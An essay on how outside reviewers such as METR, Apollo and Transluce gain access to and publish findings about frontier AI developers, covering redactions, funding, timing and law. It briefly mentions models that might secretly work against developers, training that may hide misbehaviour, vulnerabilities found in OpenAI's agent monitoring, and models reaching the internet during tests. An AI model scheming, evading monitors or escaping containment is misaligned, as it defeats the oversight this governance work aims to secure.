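In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. A communications team's job is to protect the company's image, so readers had reason to wonder whether METR could have published an embarrassing result.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and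 OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October.

The companies feared that reviewers would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the reviewers work and barring anyone reviewing one company from working at a second one at the same time. Anthropic replied that the account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

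METR published its own terms for such reviews on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish promptly, and be open about any redactions or limits on access. It proposed three subjects: incidents of AI misbehaviour inside the company (and whether training may be hiding worse ones), whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up research.

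#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its system the next day. The table follows a Reuters report carried by CNA.

| Tier | What the reviewer gets | Right to publish | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Access for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
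| Third | Access close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks.

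#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four reviewers on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) | One training run; a wider study of monitoring not yet agreed |
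| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of reviewers but argued that the terms give them far less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The reviewers can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said he had asked colleagues why reviewers were haggling over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. He said nobody had a good answer. The three had left in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders,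 so they are hardly neutral, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how access worked in practice.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it is trying to balance deep access with security and the reviewers' independence. The four narrow reviews are better than none, but they don't replace a reviewer who is free to follow a problem beyond a set scope.

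#### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should control the risks of its models, and an internal team should check those controls. An independent outsider should also assess them, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

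Under deadlines the White House published on 3 December, the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards they might check exist. They have no deadline for finishing, and the accord doesn't specify how they should work or what they should publish.

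### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows how consent to disclosure can work. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also publish its broad conclusions about risk.

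Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the extensive information it saw, which included the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods over time, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and which people had contributed to which advances. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive even for the reviewers, and the interviews left out some sensitive topics. Anthropic then redacted the detailed description of the data and most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can learn that METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but not what it looked at to reach that view.

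In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

His second reason is good. Publishing a list of the training changes that saved the most computing power would help every rival, adding to the dangerous acceleration under review and leaving everyone less time to prepare for the consequences.

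Critics reply that outsiders now have to take the central finding on trust. METR itself wrote that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence. Both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, so competent readers of the full report could have reached different answers. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if there would otherwise have been no report.

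As far as an outsider can tell, Anthropic's reasons also don't justify everything it removed. They apply strongly to how Anthropic sped up, but less strongly to how much it sped up. Even the size of an improvement can show a rival that a method is worth trying, but a rounded figure or a range would reveal less than the exact number. Neither reason explains why a trustworthy outside body could not read the full version.

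The assessment was done under older terms. McCandlish said it began well before the embedded reviews and was separate from them. Under the October agreement, Anthropic has to fit each deletion into a defined category. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as categories. Staff numbers and spending on AI agents don't obviously belong in any of these, so METR's first embedded report will be a good test of how narrow the categories are.

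### The design choices

#### Who selects and pays the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers, and under the accord companies are to hire an auditor. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants they inspected missed far more violations than auditors who were randomly assigned, paid centrally and had their work rechecked.

In AI, choosing a reviewer and paying it are already partly separate. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses their models for free, and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have no shares in the company and no funding from it. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour,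 but a reviewer that a developer might buy has a reason to review that developer favourably.

Donations can pay for serious work. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can leave, and those who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming findings. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common pool, would be a steadier source of funding. The levy need not be large, since the November assessment took METR roughly half a person-year of work.

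Random assignment is harder, because so few groups can do this work. If companies had barred reviewers from working at two developers at once, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. If the government picks the reviewers, an official who dislikes one group's politics may choose a worse reviewer. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified groups for their ideological leanings.

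It would be reasonable to start by having a body independent of both developers and reviewers keep a list of qualified reviewers, with their conflicts of interest, and choose from it. Anthropic already has a somewhat similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, though Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

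Somebody also has to check the reviewers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees the lack of such a check as the loophole in the accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from an accreditation rule, but accreditation alone would not be enough. RINA was accredited to issue SA8000 certificates, and it still certified Ali Enterprises. If a second team repeated a random sample of each reviewer's tests, the results would show more about the reviewer than accreditation does.

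#### Announcing each review at the start

If outsiders don't know that a review is under way, the company can quietly end it, and outsiders won't be able to tell it from a company that was never reviewed. Announcing the review takes almost no effort and prevents this. The announcement should name the company, the reviewer, the questions and the date the report is due.

OpenAI's November announcement did much of this. Apollo, for instance, has committed to two reports, one on what gets rewarded in training and one on testing, internal use and detection. If only one appears, people will know to ask about the other.

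Secrecy about upcoming models is the main difficulty. METR treats its relationships with developers as confidential by default, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and warns staff that even denying they have access to a model can reveal information. Announcing a review of a particular upcoming model would reveal that it exists. This is another reason to prefer regularly scheduled reviews of the whole company, which can be announced without disclosing any particular model.

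#### Interval and triggers

Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI. Suppose a similar team came for four months every year and found every weakness present during its stay. If weaknesses take two months on average to cause harm, as OpenAI's message boards may have done, the delay-time model implies that the team would catch about 50% of them, compared with 17% for a single yearly visit.

Four one-month stays, one in each quarter, would catch about 75% for the same staff time, because no gap would last more than two months. The advantage would be smaller in practice, since reviewers need time to learn how the company works and a month may be too short to find subtle problems. A sensible arrangement would keep one or two reviewers at the company all year and bring in a larger team at intervals.

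Some events should bring a review forward, most obviously a serious incident or the first internal use of a model much stronger than its predecessors. A review should also come early when a safety test stops being informative because models score near the top of it, as happened with Anthropic's tests of research ability. Only someone with standing access can see most of these events, which is the best argument for keeping a reviewer on site.

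#### Access and private interviews

Reviewers' access usually falls short for mundane reasons. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it had fixed a known problem. METR and Redwood had planned only two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. An agreement should therefore let reviewers ask for more access once they know what is missing, and give them the system the company will actually use early enough to test it.

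Reviewers need to talk to staff alone. At Ali Enterprises, managers threatened workers who might tell auditors the truth, and an observer in the room can also discourage staff from speaking openly, even without making threats. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation as well as broad access.

Under OpenAI's rule about staff statements, Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong and a reviewer shouldn't publish gossip. But asking for confirmation also reveals to OpenAI what somebody said. If only three engineers knew about a fault, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned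 it. Engineers will realise this before they speak, particularly after OpenAI has fired three of their colleagues over outside collaboration.

One remedy is to submit statements for confirmation in batches that mix statements from interviews with statements from documents. Another is to let staff speak to a government body or a second reviewer that never has to ask the company for consent. Apollo could also use interviews mainly as leads and publish what it then finds in the records.

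Giving outside reviewers access to models carries risks. OpenAI reported in August that its models had reached the public internet during tests by two outside partners, partly because of how the partners had set up the tests. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key worked only for public models, and METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive. METR's precautions include background checks, limits on which staff can see a given model's output, and yearly security tests. A developer can fairly insist on precautions like these.

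Evaluators can also withhold information from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Developers who never see a test can't train a model to pass it, so a good result is more convincing.

#### A fixed publication date

METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published a week later, so even heavy redaction need not take long. A contract should set the publication date beforehand, treat silence from the company as consent (as the IMF does for most members), and have the reviewer publish on time with any disputed passages redacted, so that the company can't gain by dragging out disputes.

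Delaying disclosure matters more for AI than for most subjects. If weaknesses cause harm an average of two months after they can first be found, 11% of those that reviewers find would cause harm within a week and 63% within two months. Only details that would help an attacker should be delayed. Reviewers can hold those back until the company has fixed the flaw or a time limit has passed, while still publishing on time that a serious flaw exists.

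#### Closed grounds for redaction

An AI company that can redact "confidential" information from a review can redact almost everything, since almost nothing inside the company is public. One contract Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are better, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But it can still remove confidential evidence behind a finding, and an outsider can't tell whether it did so to protect confidential information or to hide an unfavourable result.

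A closed list of grounds for deletion works better. It might cover customers' data, legally privileged material, details that would help an attacker, and technical methods that would let a rival copy an advance. The rules should explicitly exclude embarrassment as a ground, as the IMF's do. For each deletion, the company would have to state which ground applies and why a milder change, such as replacing a number with a range, would not be enough.

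Trade secrets in this industry also lose their value over time. A method that gave Anthropic a lead in October 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. Companies could agree to restore redacted passages after 12 months unless they can show that the information is still valuable. That would be too late to serve as a warning, but it would let outsiders check whether the reviewer had judged well, and reviewers who expect this check will be more careful. No developer appears to have tried this.

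#### The right to explain what is missing

The right to tell readers whether redactions removed anything important is the easiest protection on the list for developers to grant, and they have already accepted it. METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions of its four-company report had been redacted, except where the text noted otherwise. In November, it told readers that redactions in the Anthropic case had removed important material. Because METR makes such a statement either way, readers can tell minor redactions from ones that matter to the conclusions.

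The best reviews link each omission to the conclusion it affects. METR's November report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. Reviewers can also compare a company's public account with its private one, as METR did when it wrote that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

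METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the information it had to remove. Even when a report can tell readers that key evidence is missing, they still can't examine that evidence.

#### A full version for someone else

A second outside reviewer should therefore read the uncut report. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether research has sped up dangerously, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of judging correctly. One reviewer's "yes" should raise the reader's estimate to 80%. If a second reviewer studies the same evidence and independently agrees, the estimate should rise to 94%. The gain is smaller if both reviewers rely on the same figures from the company or share the same assumptions, so the second should ideally come from a different background.

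A government body may be able to act, not just agree or disagree. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. A standing arrangement with a technical agency would be faster and less theatrical than a subpoena. Companies may worry that their secrets will leak, or that the government wants them for its own purposes. A reading room that allows no copies would reduce the first risk but not the second.

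The accord's committee of directors is a weaker option. It will receive the auditors' reports, and its independent directors may ask awkward questions, but they answer to shareholders who would lose money if the company slowed down.

#### Public follow-up

Findings about Silicon Valley Bank remained unresolved and confidential while the danger grew. The accord calls for internal teams and directors to make sure problems get fixed, but it gives the public no way to know whether that happens.

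The company should publish a reply by a set date, stating for each main finding whether it agrees, what it will do and by when. The reviewer should then repeat the relevant test rather than read a description of the fix. In October, METR and Redwood published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in which they found several new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI and METR agree on the broader monitoring assessment they have discussed, it could start by retesting those vulnerabilities. SecureBio is already doing something similar at Anthropic, where it reviewed one risk report and then moved on to the next.

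### Whether strict terms would make developers refuse

The usual objection is that developers can refuse, and reviewers take it seriously. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about the Hugging Face attack, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

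Strict disclosure terms can reveal less than lenient ones if they lead companies to refuse review. Suppose every company accepts lenient terms, which let the public learn of 40% of serious weaknesses at the companies reviewed, while strict terms would reveal 80%. If the weaknesses are spread evenly among companies, strict terms reveal more as long as fewer than half of the companies refuse. But if one company has 60% of all the weaknesses and it alone refuses, strict terms reveal only 32% of the total. The second case is plausible because the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse.

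Recent experience suggests that developers will give reviewers more freedom to publish than they first offer. Anthropic reportedly wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but ten days later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings. It also let METR publish an uncomfortable assessment shortly before its planned public share sale. The researchers' letter had come out in September, and press reports and METR's published terms appeared during those ten days, but nobody outside the talks knows which of these, if any, changed Anthropic's position. Reviewers probably get better terms when they publish a common set than when each negotiates alone.

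Instead of refusing outright, developers can accept good publication terms and narrow the questions. OpenAI's agreement with METR covers one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. Every reviewer should publish what it asked for alongside what it got. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

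Reviewers should also distinguish the terms they need from those they would like. An announcement at the start, freedom over the conclusions, a fixed date and the right to explain redactions reveal no trade secrets. A company's refusal of these terms is therefore hard to excuse, and reviewers should respond by declining the review and saying why. The breadth of access and the list of redaction grounds can place a real burden on the company, so reviewers can reasonably accept less on these in the first year. Both sides should agree on all the terms before anyone knows the results, as the IMF and governments do with reports on loans.

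### What law could settle

If the law required reviews, developers could no longer refuse them, and reviewers would have less reason to worry about being invited back. The accord states that it may in time make sense to turn its steps into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

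Illinois has gone furthest among American states. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The requirement begins only in January 2028, a long wait in a field where Anthropic finished training two new models in 16 weeks. The developers will also commission the audits themselves. And because a compliance audit checks only whether a company follows its rules, a company could pass even if those rules don't cover the main danger.

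California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing new models, but it doesn't require an audit. Its redaction rules are worth copying. A developer can redact its published documents only on listed grounds, must describe and justify the redactions as far as those grounds allow, and must keep the redacted information for five years. The grounds are still broad because they include trade secrets, and the rules cover the developer's documents, not a reviewer's. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports and doesn't require an audit.

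The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find anyone qualified. They must also give the EU's AI Office an uncut report on each such model, while the public gets at most a summary. The uncut report comes close to the full version for a government body described above, although the company writes it. The code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which would undermine the European rules as well as the Californian and New York ones.

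*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, sets out a more ambitious model with four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI the same month to promote such audits, and AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill. Levels would help readers tell reviews apart, since "independent review" now describes both six weeks with selected models and a reviewer working inside the company. A law could also require higher levels as auditors become able to provide them, instead of fixing today's methods in statute.

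Law is best suited to choices where companies and the public have opposing interests and the answer doesn't depend on technical detail. These choices are who assigns and pays the reviewer, the announcement, the publication date, the grounds for redaction, protection for staff who talk, and a government body's right to read everything. The reviewer's questions should stay flexible, because a list written in early 2026 would probably have left out message boards.

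Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law in exchange for federal rules. He thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Illinois let developers choose their own auditors, so if Congress overrides the Illinois audits before they begin, whatever replaces them should at least specify who makes that choice.
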